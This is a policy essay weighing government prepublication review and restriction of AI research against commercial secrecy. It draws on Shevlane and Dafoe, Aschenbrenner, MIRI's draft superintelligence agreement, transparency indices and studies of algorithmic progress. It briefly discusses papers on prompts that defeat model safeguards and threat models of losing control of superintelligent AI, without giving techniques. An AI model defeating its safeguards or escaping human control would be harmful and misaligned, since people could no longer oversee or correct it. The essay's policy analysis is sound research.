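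The post relies on anecdotes from current and former employees. Some mentioned public relations as a reason for not publishing, and others mentioned long embargoes. The post acknowledges that much of the work may be unpublished for innocent reasons. Writing a paper takes time, some results would help attackers, and some researchers worry that descriptions of bad behaviour will end up in future models' training data. The post's closest documented parallel comes from self-driving cars, where a 2025 study found that companies were reluctant to share crash data because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive asset.

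A government reviewer has no products to sell but may have other motives. An agency that uses a model, or wants to exploit a rival's, could prefer to keep that model's weaknesses out of the literature. The NSA's advice to IBM kept weaknesses in foreign ciphers out of the literature. Critics can also argue that the power to decide tends to expand. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) describes a policy, since reversed, under which Anthropic could silently degrade a model's answers when users seemed to be training competing systems. He objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to decide. He was writing about companies, but the objection applies at least as well to an agency that reviews papers in secret.

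### When publishing helps defenders

The harm argument often relies on a stronger claim, that publishing dangerous research makes people safer because it lets them prepare. This claim comes from computer security and became prominent in AI in February 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that the decision endangered open publication in the field and asked OpenAI to give academics the full model. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that withholding it was futile.

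In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether arguments about software flaws also apply to AI research. Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or learning it from each other, and whether they could use it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone," capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. How much publication helps defenders depends on the same questions, and also on how many people would start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it could spread. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask what decision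 they would want the whole field to make.

Software flaws do well on this test. Attackers are likely to find them independently, programmers can often write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates distribute it. Research on uranium enrichment does badly, because a centrifuge design helps a country build bombs but does not help it build better bunkers. Shevlane and Dafoe place AI nearer the bad end than computer security, because AI often exploits ordinary social habits. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, they exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which cannot be patched. Software that detects fakes is of limited help, since attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

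Shevlane and Dafoe's paper therefore weakens the claim that openness is generally the safer policy. It weakens the rest of the harm argument less, because their framework deliberately leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and civilian control of science, and covers mainly deliberate misuse, not accidents. They add that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which outsiders need to know to hold the laboratories to account.

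The framework also suggests that different AI papers deserve different treatment. Publishing a cheaper way to train models would mostly help well-funded developers who had not found it themselves, and no patch would cancel their gain. A paper showing that a certain kind of prompt defeats a model's safeguards is more like a software flaw. Attackers may well find the prompt themselves, and the developer can try to fix its model centrally, so publication after a private warning probably helps defenders. A reviewer who followed the framework would approve most papers on defeating safeguards and scrutinize those on cheaper training.

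A government reviewer would have trouble separating AI safety research from commercial research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as a way to make models follow human wishes, and it then helped turn language models into profitable chatbots. Research on supervising very capable models has the same double use. Davida made a similar complaint about cryptography, that nobody could separate basic from applied research.

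### Replies to the harm argument

Most of the evidence for the harm argument, including that from Hooker, Strauss and colleagues, and the Coalition, concerns secrecy that companies chose without any government review. It shows that secrecy does harm, but gives little indication of how much secrecy a review would add. An agency that saw unpublished company work might even improve outside checking if it had a duty to publish safety problems as well as the power to suppress methods.

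Supporters can also narrow the restriction. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months, but that these should ideally cover only work that increases general AI capabilities. Research on bias or on how people use chatbots would continue as before. This answers much of the third premise and some of the second, provided that reviewers can tell which work increases general capabilities. The cryptography reviews are somewhat encouraging because they did little visible harm, but they covered a tiny field compared with AI.

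A compulsory scheme would also face legal challenges. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) look for lawful ways to constrain dangerous AI, yet they call the classification of AI research a classic prior restraint.

### Where the two arguments conflict

The redundancy argument has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, review adds nothing to what companies already withhold, whether or not their secrecy is good. In the strong form, company secrecy is enough, so the government can leave the matter to the companies. Someone who accepts the harm argument can accept only the weak form, because they think company secrecy already keeps independent researchers from checking safety claims and may keep useful safety results from rival developers.

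The critics also disagree about the value of university research. Those who call review redundant think this research matters least, while those who call review harmful think the public can hardly do without it. Both can be right if academics contribute little to frontier training methods but a great deal to finding faults in the resulting systems. Strauss and colleagues support the second point, reporting that research on ethics and bias now receives attention only from academics. But if small academic groups do find important training methods, the redundancy argument fails because a review would have something to catch. A mistaken review would also do more harm.

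Two opponents of the same review bill could therefore disagree about a later bill on company disclosure. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have structured access to companies' usage records and training datasets, with legal protection to make disclosure easier. Someone who opposed review because they thought trade secrecy made it unnecessary would have good reason to oppose that access too.

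## The case for government restriction of AI methods

Supporters of restriction agree with the critics that company secrecy is already widespread. Some supporters want the government to protect those secrets from foreign states, while others want to stop everyone, including the discoverers, from using new methods to build more powerful AI. Both groups would limit what researchers publish, but only the second would restrict the leading companies' own AI development.

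### Protection from rivals

The protection argument concerns theft and careless disclosure:

1. Some unpublished methods would let a foreign state build much better AI with the chips it already has.
2. If a foreign state gets such a method, the whole country bears the loss, while the company loses only some of its profits.
3. A company spends on secrecy only up to what it stands to lose itself, and a company that takes more precautions than its competitors falls behind them.
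4. Private companies cannot hold off a determined foreign intelligence service without government help.
5. The government should therefore require or provide more protection than companies would choose, and should sometimes forbid a disclosure that a company is happy to make.

Aschenbrenner made an early version of this argument in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead of foreign ones if they kept their methods secret, and thought this advantage could equal having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He guessed that US export controls on chips had roughly tripled Chinese laboratories' computing costs, and complained that American laboratories were leaking methods worth just as much.

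Aschenbrenner's case for the third premise is about competition. Suppose strict security slows a laboratory's research by 10 per cent. A laboratory that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors, so none wants to go first. If all of them adopt it, none falls behind the others, and the country's lead grows at 90 per cent of the old speed. He compares this with having no lead because spies have taken everything.

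That comparison is lopsided because it sets a small slowdown against total theft. The measures he proposes would probably slow research by far more than 10 per cent. They include data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, researchers working in the sealed rooms that governments use for classified material, constant monitoring of staff, and limits on their freedom to leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strictest protection to change how laboratories work, and think some of it may need government support.

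In support of the fourth premise, Aschenbrenner points out that a government can vet employees intensively and imprison people who leak. He is more hopeful about protecting methods than model weights, since perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough. He also admires quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. This example slightly weakens his case, because it shows private firms protecting short, valuable ideas without government help. But trading firms mostly guard against competitors, and few foreign intelligence services are likely to make them a priority.

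### What the company and the country would each spend

The second and third premises describe what economists call a spillover, a cost that falls on people who have no part in the decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a method is worth 1 to the company that found it, and that its theft by a foreign state would cost the country 10, including the company's own loss of 1. The company can buy one of four levels of security. Each total is the price of the security plus the expected loss, which is the chance of theft multiplied by the damage.

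| Security | Price | Chance of theft | Company's total | Country's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80% | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 40% | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 20% | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Proof against most spies | 1.5 | 5% | 1.55 | 2.0 |

The company minimises its total cost by buying ordinary security, but this leaves the country badly exposed. The country would do best with the most expensive level, which costs more than the method is worth to the company. No company that cared only about profit would buy it, even if it prevented every theft.

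This result depends on the assumption that theft costs the country 10. At these prices, if theft cost the country less than 2, ordinary security would also be the better choice for the country, and the government would have no reason to step in. Nobody has measured the real cost. It is lower when the foreign laboratory would soon have found the method itself, because theft then saves the laboratory only a few months.

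The example supports security requirements or subsidies better than it supports prepublication review. Moving from ordinary security to the top level costs an extra 1.4 and reduces the country's expected loss by 3.5, so the government could pay the full extra cost and the country would still gain. The case for stopping publication arises later, once the company's domestic competitors have caught up. If the company would then gain 0.1 from publishing while the country would still lose 3, the company would publish unless an outside rule or request stopped it.

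It is not clear how often this happens, since a method that every American company knows may have reached China too. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that the leading companies in both countries probably already understand most industry-level technical information about AI progress. It recommends that companies voluntarily publish more of this information, except for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

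Aschenbrenner's historical example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who found by measurement in 1940 that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. Fermi wanted to publish, but his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him, reluctantly, to keep the result secret. Early the next year a German physicist got the same measurement wrong, and the German project turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes that Fermi's figure would have exposed the mistake, though nobody can test that. Fermi had no product to protect, so the story is a better argument for restraint at universities than at companies.

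### Recent supporters

The protection argument has since moved into mainstream policy writing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that private companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentives to manage risks to the national interest (CNAS, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar mismatch between companies' incentives and AI harms in general. For example, when people use an image generator to make fake intimate pictures of others, the harm falls on the people depicted rather than on the company that released the generator.

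Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that poor security at AI companies has more serious consequences for the country than poor security in a typical industry (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She said researchers often take algorithmic secrets with them when they change employers. She also warned against attributing Chinese advances only to theft, since Chinese scientists are innovative themselves.

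Proposals for government action often concern people more than papers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes two options. The government could extend its security clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive jobs, or it could run selected checks on them, such as a search for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The second option may suit laboratories better, because the United States normally grants clearances only to citizens.

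### Restraint

The restraint argument would apply even if no company ever lost a secret:

1. Nobody knows how to control AI that far exceeds human abilities, and building it could lead to human extinction.
2. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods, so a limit on computing power alone would let it keep improving.
3. A new method becomes dangerous when someone uses it to build a more capable system, whether or not anybody else knows it.
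4. Nobody can reliably predict which improvement will produce a system too powerful to control.
5. Governments should therefore stop both the search for such methods and their use, in every country.

The most detailed case for government restriction is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend those in the draft as unavoidable. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable.

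The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Someone who thinks developers will learn to control more powerful systems as they build them has little reason to accept the conclusion. Some developers hope AI systems will do much of the necessary safety research, which would require continued progress. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough to work on it.

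They give three reasons for the second premise. The first is that the computation needed falls steadily, by their estimate about threefold a year. The second is that single discoveries can save much more, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold. The third is that a different approach to AI might need few specialised chips.

Gradual progress in AI methods would undermine the hardware limits that Scher and colleagues propose. Their agreement would let anyone own up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would need two years to complete the largest training run the agreement allows. If methods kept improving threefold a year, about five chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time one year later. After three years a single chip would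 be more than enough, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

### What the draft agreement would ban and monitor

The United States and China would lead the draft agreement and try to bring in every other country. The agreement would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, a limit that some 2025 models had already exceeded, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models on monitored chips.

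The research restrictions would cover four kinds of work:

- methods that significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computation needed to train it
- ways of training AI across scattered sites, or otherwise evading the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would sort this work into prohibited and controlled research. Nobody could carry out prohibited research, and member states could not fund, teach, host or publish it. Controlled research could continue, but governments would monitor it and make it available to the office for review. This resembles the NSA's review of cryptography papers, but it would be compulsory and would cover the research itself as well as manuscripts. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling,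 would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

The agreement would also restrict the use of methods already discovered. Training runs in the monitored range could use only techniques on an approved list, with no exception for confidential methods. An inspector who found an unfamiliar technique would have evidence of banned research, and a company that discovered one in secret would have trouble profiting from it.

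Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start by restricting publication and funding domestically, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. If researchers couldn't publish a certain kind of work or get grants for it, most would move to something else, and the work would become disreputable. The purpose is to shrink the field, whereas the NSA wanted cryptographers to continue their research but remove a few passages from their papers.

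This starting point does not fit the third premise well, because each company could continue with its own discoveries until the other restrictions arrived. The same document's hypothetical international plan begins instead with declarations and the tracking of chips and research, and restricts research only in its third stage.

### Faster in secret or not at all

If an American laboratory found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation, a government that followed either Aschenbrenner or the draft agreement would object to a professor publishing it. Aschenbrenner's approach would restrict the method to cleared staff and have the laboratory use it at once, before China found something similar. The draft agreement would instead have the laboratory report the discovery through a secure channel, so that officials could contain it, and then leave it unused.

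The disagreement is about how much time safety work needs. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of one or two years because the leader could then spend, say, six extra months on safety. If the lead were only a month or two, he expects a breakneck race with no time for caution. Scher and colleagues think that making such systems safe could take decades, so a lead of one or two years would help little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want an international agreement.

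China is the likely thief if the aim is to protect AI methods, but restraint would require its cooperation. Under the draft, each country would provide auditors for selected high-risk organisations and help interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead. Officials who have spent years trying to keep Chinese intelligence out of American laboratories might find these terms hard to accept.

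Barnett and Scher rated a US national project, a scenario they trace partly to Aschenbrenner, as carrying a high risk of losing control of AI, of war and of lasting authoritarian rule, but a low risk of misuse by terrorists. They rated an international halt as low risk in every category except authoritarian rule, which they rated medium. These ratings are the judgments of two people who already favour a halt. Aschenbrenner would reject them because he expects a race that China might win whether or not America takes part.

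Companies prefer the protection argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic asked the government to share classified intelligence about threats, and that AI companies presented their progress as vital to national security and opposed a pause. Fist and colleagues take a middle position. They want to extend the American lead to gain time, and to prepare thresholds at which the government would push companies to move resources away from the riskiest research. They aren't certain that slowing this research would do more good than harm.

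### Concentrated power

The main objection to the protection argument is that protection would leave the most powerful AI with a few companies and the security agencies that protect them. Small firms and universities could not afford guarded data centres or vetted staff. Secrecy would also hide what those companies were doing from voters, courts and most of Congress. Scher and colleagues warn that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, and stronger secrecy could make such control easier to establish unnoticed.

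Aschenbrenner answers that weak security would give the same power to an authoritarian state. That may be a reason to accept some concentration of power, but it provides no check on the people who hold it.

Toner has a better answer, which is to separate information that helps a competitor from information the public needs. She would have companies disclose test results, the goals they train their models to pursue, why they think their precautions are sufficient, and how far AI is automating their own research. She also wants protection for employees who report dangers. Sensitive material could go only to the government, or to auditors working inside the company under a confidentiality agreement. She argues that the information she wants disclosed overlaps very little with trade secrets.

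This would deal with much of the secrecy if disclosure rules were introduced together with the security rules. It would do less about concentration, since five companies could still own everything that mattered even if the public were well informed.

The draft agreement raises a similar problem, because it would give governments new powers to track researchers and inspect computers. Scher and colleagues reply that a private race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, and propose narrow legal powers, transparency and international controls as safeguards.

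### An unenforceable ban

Critics doubt that anyone could enforce restrictions on AI methods. Barnett's study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 suggests that research on methods can be done on a small scale, and the draft would leave unmonitored clusters large enough for much of it. A government could also cheat by hiding a few dozen scientists in a military laboratory. If cautious countries obeyed a ban and others did not, the least cautious would take the lead.

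Supporters of restriction reply that a discovery on a small cluster does not by itself produce a dangerous system. Someone must still use it in a large training run, which needs thousands of expensive chips, and inspectors can find chips more easily than ideas. Governments could also monitor the researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview many of these people, track their job changes and offer asylum to those who report violations. They could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. If a state openly defied the agreement, members could move from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its AI hardware.

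Scher and colleagues admit that a project with a few researchers and ordinary computers might escape notice, and that their plan relies on AI continuing to need large amounts of computing power. The reply is therefore fairly strong against a secret project to train a huge model but weak against a small group looking for a kind of AI that needs less computing power, and weakest if the method makes large training runs unnecessary.

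The draft by Scher and colleagues may also be going out of date. When they wrote it, they thought existing AI systems were not obviously capable of doing much to advance superintelligence themselves. By 2026, Fist and colleagues saw empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. If that progress continues, a company could search for new methods with models it already has, on chips it may legally use. Scher and colleagues say governments would then have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more invasive measures than those in the draft.

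## Who still publishes AI methods, and what a review would catch

Critics who call government review redundant assume that the most important AI methods would stay unpublished even if the government did nothing. Outsiders cannot check this directly, because they have no list of the methods that companies hold back. But they can follow changes in the companies' publication rules and, for a few well-documented models, trace where each method came from.

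### How the companies closed, 2023 to 2025

Google and OpenAI both moved to restrict their AI research releases in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, the Washington Post reported that Google would release AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its own products. Google worried that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

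In March 2023 OpenAI released its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which gives the model's scores on professional exams and other tests. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computation used to train it, how the company assembled the data, and the training method. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share its research widely, because AI would eventually become too powerful to give away.

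A company that keeps a method secret because it fears the method itself, rather than to stay ahead of rivals, may stay quiet even after those rivals have caught up. Outsiders cannot tell which reason decided a particular case.

The change had spread by February 2024, when Albergotti reported that leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers altogether. Anthropic told him that it would still publish all its safety research but was holding back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford, told him that large companies still published many papers, but these were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked. A count of papers would therefore understate the change. Even so, Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a general decline in published AI research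 between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported tighter rules at DeepMind, where seven current and former scientists complained of stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the story as saying that DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. The scientists also said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research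 for competitive advantage*.

An embargo only delays publication. If DeepMind publishes a method after six months, foreign laboratories still get it, and a government reviewer would still have to decide whether to object.

A later dispute at OpenAI is weaker evidence about methods, because it concerned economic research. In December 2025 WIRED reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing its economists' findings on the harm AI might do, such as job losses. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two employees quit over this. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). A reviewer looking for national security risks would have little interest in papers about jobs.

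The broadest measure of company openness is an annual index by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, who score AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives an average score of 41, which is 17 points lower than in 2024 but 4 points higher than in 2023. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives an average of 40. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

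Part of the fall is due to the researchers raising the standard for several indicators, adding new ones and scoring four companies for the first time. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

A company can also score low on the index by withholding its data and saying little about its users, yet still publish the insights a rival wants. DeepSeek scored only 32, although it had described how it trained its models in enough detail for outsiders to list the techniques.

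### Who publishes methods in 2026

Universities publish the most papers. Strauss and colleagues counted 6,104 papers on generative AI from six leading American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and 2,157 from five large AI companies. The company papers were cited more, averaging 78 citations each compared with 22 for university papers, after the researchers divided the credit for joint papers among the authors' employers. Citations accumulate over years, so the gap partly reflects a time when companies published more freely.

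Nobody seems to have made a similar count for 2026. In June The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wanted academics to publish more research openly because the frontier companies were publishing less.

Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, also publish methods. The best evidence is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. All concern pre-training, the long main training run that produces a language model. OpenAI's only entry dates from July 2022 and Google's last from May 2023. Of the twelve later entries, five came from DeepSeek, three from Meta, two from American universities, and one each from Microsoft and a company in Singapore.

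Twelve entries is a small sample, and Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, which probably inflates DeepSeek's share. Still, the dates fit the press reports. After the spring of 2023, these two developers took new methods from their own work, each other and universities, and hardly any from the companies that had stopped explaining their models.

Both models date from 2024, so the list cannot show whether DeepSeek and Meta are still as open. In 2026, Scher still expected that anyone without access to the frontier companies' methods could learn from the open-source community, perhaps several months behind. Much of that community is outside the United States, where an American review could not stop it from publishing.

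The frontier companies still publish on subjects they choose, as Anthropic does with its safety papers. In a more unusual case, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026, written by a model it had not released, and introduced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) lists among the results a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. OpenAI warned that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

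A mathematician can use these proofs without knowing how OpenAI trained the model that wrote them. An agency reviewing the manuscripts for algorithmic insights would probably have approved nearly all of them, and would have learned more about what the model could do than about how to build one. It would have had more reason to read them closely if it had been worried about encryption.

### What a small group can discover

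What universities published would matter little if only the largest companies could find important methods. To test this, Barnett added up the arithmetic operations in the original paper's experiments for each of his 36 innovations and noted the speed of the hardware. A limit on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit on hardware speed equal to eight H100s.

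Barnett found the hardware's speed for only 23 of the 36, and 14 of those needed roughly eight H100s or less. He counted only the experiments that the inventors reported, which leaves out failed attempts and any later tests at full scale.

Barnett classes 29 of the 36 innovations as industry work and seven as academic, and four of the seven are American. A Google researcher working with eight chips can also ask colleagues what worked on eight thousand, which a professor usually can't do.

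Finding methods is also becoming more expensive. Barnett estimates that the hardware used to develop a typical innovation has roughly doubled in speed each year, faster than chips have become cheaper. If the trend continued, the median innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. His finding that half the innovations needed few chips describes the decade up to 2024 and probably overstates what a small group can do in 2026.

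In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, removing one innovation at a time, and measured how much more computation the models needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations saved less than half the computation. Together, all the changes they tested made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as the kind of network that came before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the innovations partly duplicate one another.

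Two innovations, the transformer and Chinchilla, brought larger gains as models grew. Chinchilla is a rule DeepMind published in 2022 for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the training budget of a notable model in 2023. They estimated that at this scale the transformer made training about 352 times as efficient as the older design. Chinchilla added a factor of 3.7, and everything else they considered added a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,400. If each doubling of efficiency counts equally, the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88 per cent of that gain.

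This extrapolation is very long, because the largest model they trained had 29 million weights and frontier models have many billions. They did not test improvements in training data, which companies disclose especially little about, and they stopped at innovations from 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reached a compatible result with different experiments. It found that advances that do not depend on large amounts of computing gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times in a small model.

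The transformer shows how Barnett's and Gundlach's findings can both be right, even though Barnett's make small groups seem important and Gundlach's make them seem marginal. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. The experiments behind the Chinchilla rule used about 2,600 times as many operations. A small group could have found the transformer, but learning how valuable it was required a great deal of computing.

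The transformer paper was about machine translation, and a government reviewer would have had to guess its value from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A cautious reviewer might hold back many modest-looking papers to catch an important one that a lenient reviewer would let through.

### An estimate of what a review would catch

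A review is useful only if it stops a foreign laboratory from learning something it would not otherwise have learned. The number of papers that meet this test each year is the product of four quantities:

papers authors would otherwise publish × share the agency flags × share of those that then stay unpublished × share of those that foreign laboratories could not obtain elsewhere

The table works through an example. Only the number of papers comes from AI research, and the last two shares are invented.

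| Step | Value | Papers left per year | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 1,160 | 1,160 | Strauss and colleagues' count for six universities, averaged over five and a quarter years |
| Flagged as sensitive | 4.3% | 50 | NSA reviews of cryptography papers, 2 of about 46 |
| Withheld after flagging | 50% | 25 | Invented |
| Not available abroad within a year | 25% | 6 | Invented |

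On these numbers, the agency would read 1,160 papers to keep six from foreign laboratories. The count covers only six universities, so it is too low for the whole country. If the rest of American academia published four times as many papers as these six, the number withheld would be about 30. Adding the five large companies would raise the university figure by about a third. Exempting safety research would make little difference, since Strauss and colleagues put only 13 per cent of the university papers in that category.

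The share flagged is an illustration, not a forecast. Two papers flagged out of 46 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 15 per cent, which would put the final answer between 1 paper and about 21 if the other values stayed the same. The cryptography reviewers also had a fairly specific danger in mind, whereas an agency that flagged every paper offering a cheaper way to train a model might flag far more than 4 per cent.

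If cryptography is any guide, a review would probably withhold less than half of papers, since the NSA generally asked for small changes instead of suppression. A compulsory scheme could withhold more. A voluntary one would depend on how the agency treated authors, as it did in the 1980s.

The share that foreign laboratories could not obtain elsewhere is the hardest to estimate. A third of the innovations in Barnett's list came from outside the United States, and foreign laboratories can also work out unpublished methods themselves. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. But the attack on ciphers that IBM kept quiet at the NSA's request stayed out of the open literature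 for about sixteen years. IBM's secret concerned a hidden weakness, though, whereas every rival can see that a released reasoning model exists.

The estimate also treats all papers alike, though a few matter much more than the rest. American universities produced three of the innovations on Barnett's list between May 2022 and May 2024, or one or two a year. One was FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out the transformer's central calculation without changing the result. The true number may be higher, because other models may have used other academic methods, but it is probably still tiny compared with the 1,160 papers. The review would succeed only if those few were among the fifty it flagged.

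A ban on publishing FlashAttention would have kept it from American companies as well as Chinese ones, unless the agency had some way to share it privately with the American companies. Meta, for example, used it in Llama 3.

The clearest case of a paper that a review might usefully have caught came from Meta. In April 2024 its researchers published a method for training a model to predict several upcoming words at once instead of one. Their experiments used more computation than any others in Barnett's list, so few universities could have done the work. DeepSeek drew on the method for DeepSeek-V3, released that December. The redundancy argument fails here, because Meta had the resources of a frontier company and published anyway. A reviewer might have asked Meta to wait, but Barnett lists the work as partly French, so an American agency might not have controlled all of it.

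Cases like this depend on a company choosing to be open, and Meta's large fall in the transparency index suggests that it has become less open. If the remaining open companies also become closed, the redundancy argument will get stronger for company papers. It would weaken again if DeepMind and others began releasing large amounts of their embargoed work.

### What would settle the dispute

All these figures come from published methods. Barnett's list cannot include techniques that OpenAI or Anthropic has kept secret, so it cannot show what share of important methods is published. That share may be small. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that every frontier company regularly discovers many methods that save computation.

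The companies have the missing data. An auditor bound to confidentiality could ask each one for a list of the methods it adopted in, say, 2023, with the date of first use. The auditor could then check which of them have since been published, who published them, and how long that took. The companies might agree, since old methods have lost much of their commercial value.

If the results showed that most of the methods were still unpublished and no rival had found them, reviewing company papers would add little, as the redundancy critics believe. If American academics had published many of the methods within a year or two, a review of university papers could have caught some of them. If Chinese laboratories had published them first, an American review could not have kept them secret.

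Researchers could also test reviewers by giving a panel of experts several hundred papers from 2022, with the authors' names removed, and asking which would matter for frontier models. They could then check the panel's choices against the methods used in models from 2024 and 2025, where developers had described them. The panel would need members who had not followed the field closely since 2022, or they would recognise the papers that had turned out to matter. If the panel picked out FlashAttention while flagging only a few dozen other papers, that would be good evidence that a review could work. If it had to flag a third of the papers to find FlashAttention, critics who say review would harm research could cite that figure.

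As an easier step, Barnett proposes interviewing researchers about how much computing they actually use, including on failed experiments. He also wants to extend his list to other open models and to methods applied after pre-training, where much recent progress has occurred. A version covering the open-weight models of 2026 would show whether universities still supply any of those models' methods, and how many of the methods come from American authors whom a review could reach.

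## How well companies keep their methods from rivals and foreign states

A company that doesn't publish a method may still fail to keep it secret. An employee may copy files or describe the method in a job interview, and a rival may work out part of it by studying the product. If this is rare, commercial secrecy already prevents most of the spread that a government limit could prevent. If it is common, the case for government protection is strong, though not necessarily the case for prepublication review.

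Nobody has published a count of the methods companies have lost to rivals and foreign states. The evidence consists of expert opinion on how thefts could happen, a few court cases, and estimates of how closely rivals follow the leading companies.

### What the RAND panel thought

In the fullest study of the problem, from RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked twenty specialists how an outsider could obtain an algorithmic insight and which precautions would prevent it. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten worked through the material on their own. The specialists judged whether each kind of attack was feasible for attackers at five levels of strength, and whether a defender could counter it. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5 and adjusted their draft precautions where the attackers' and defenders' scores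 were far apart.

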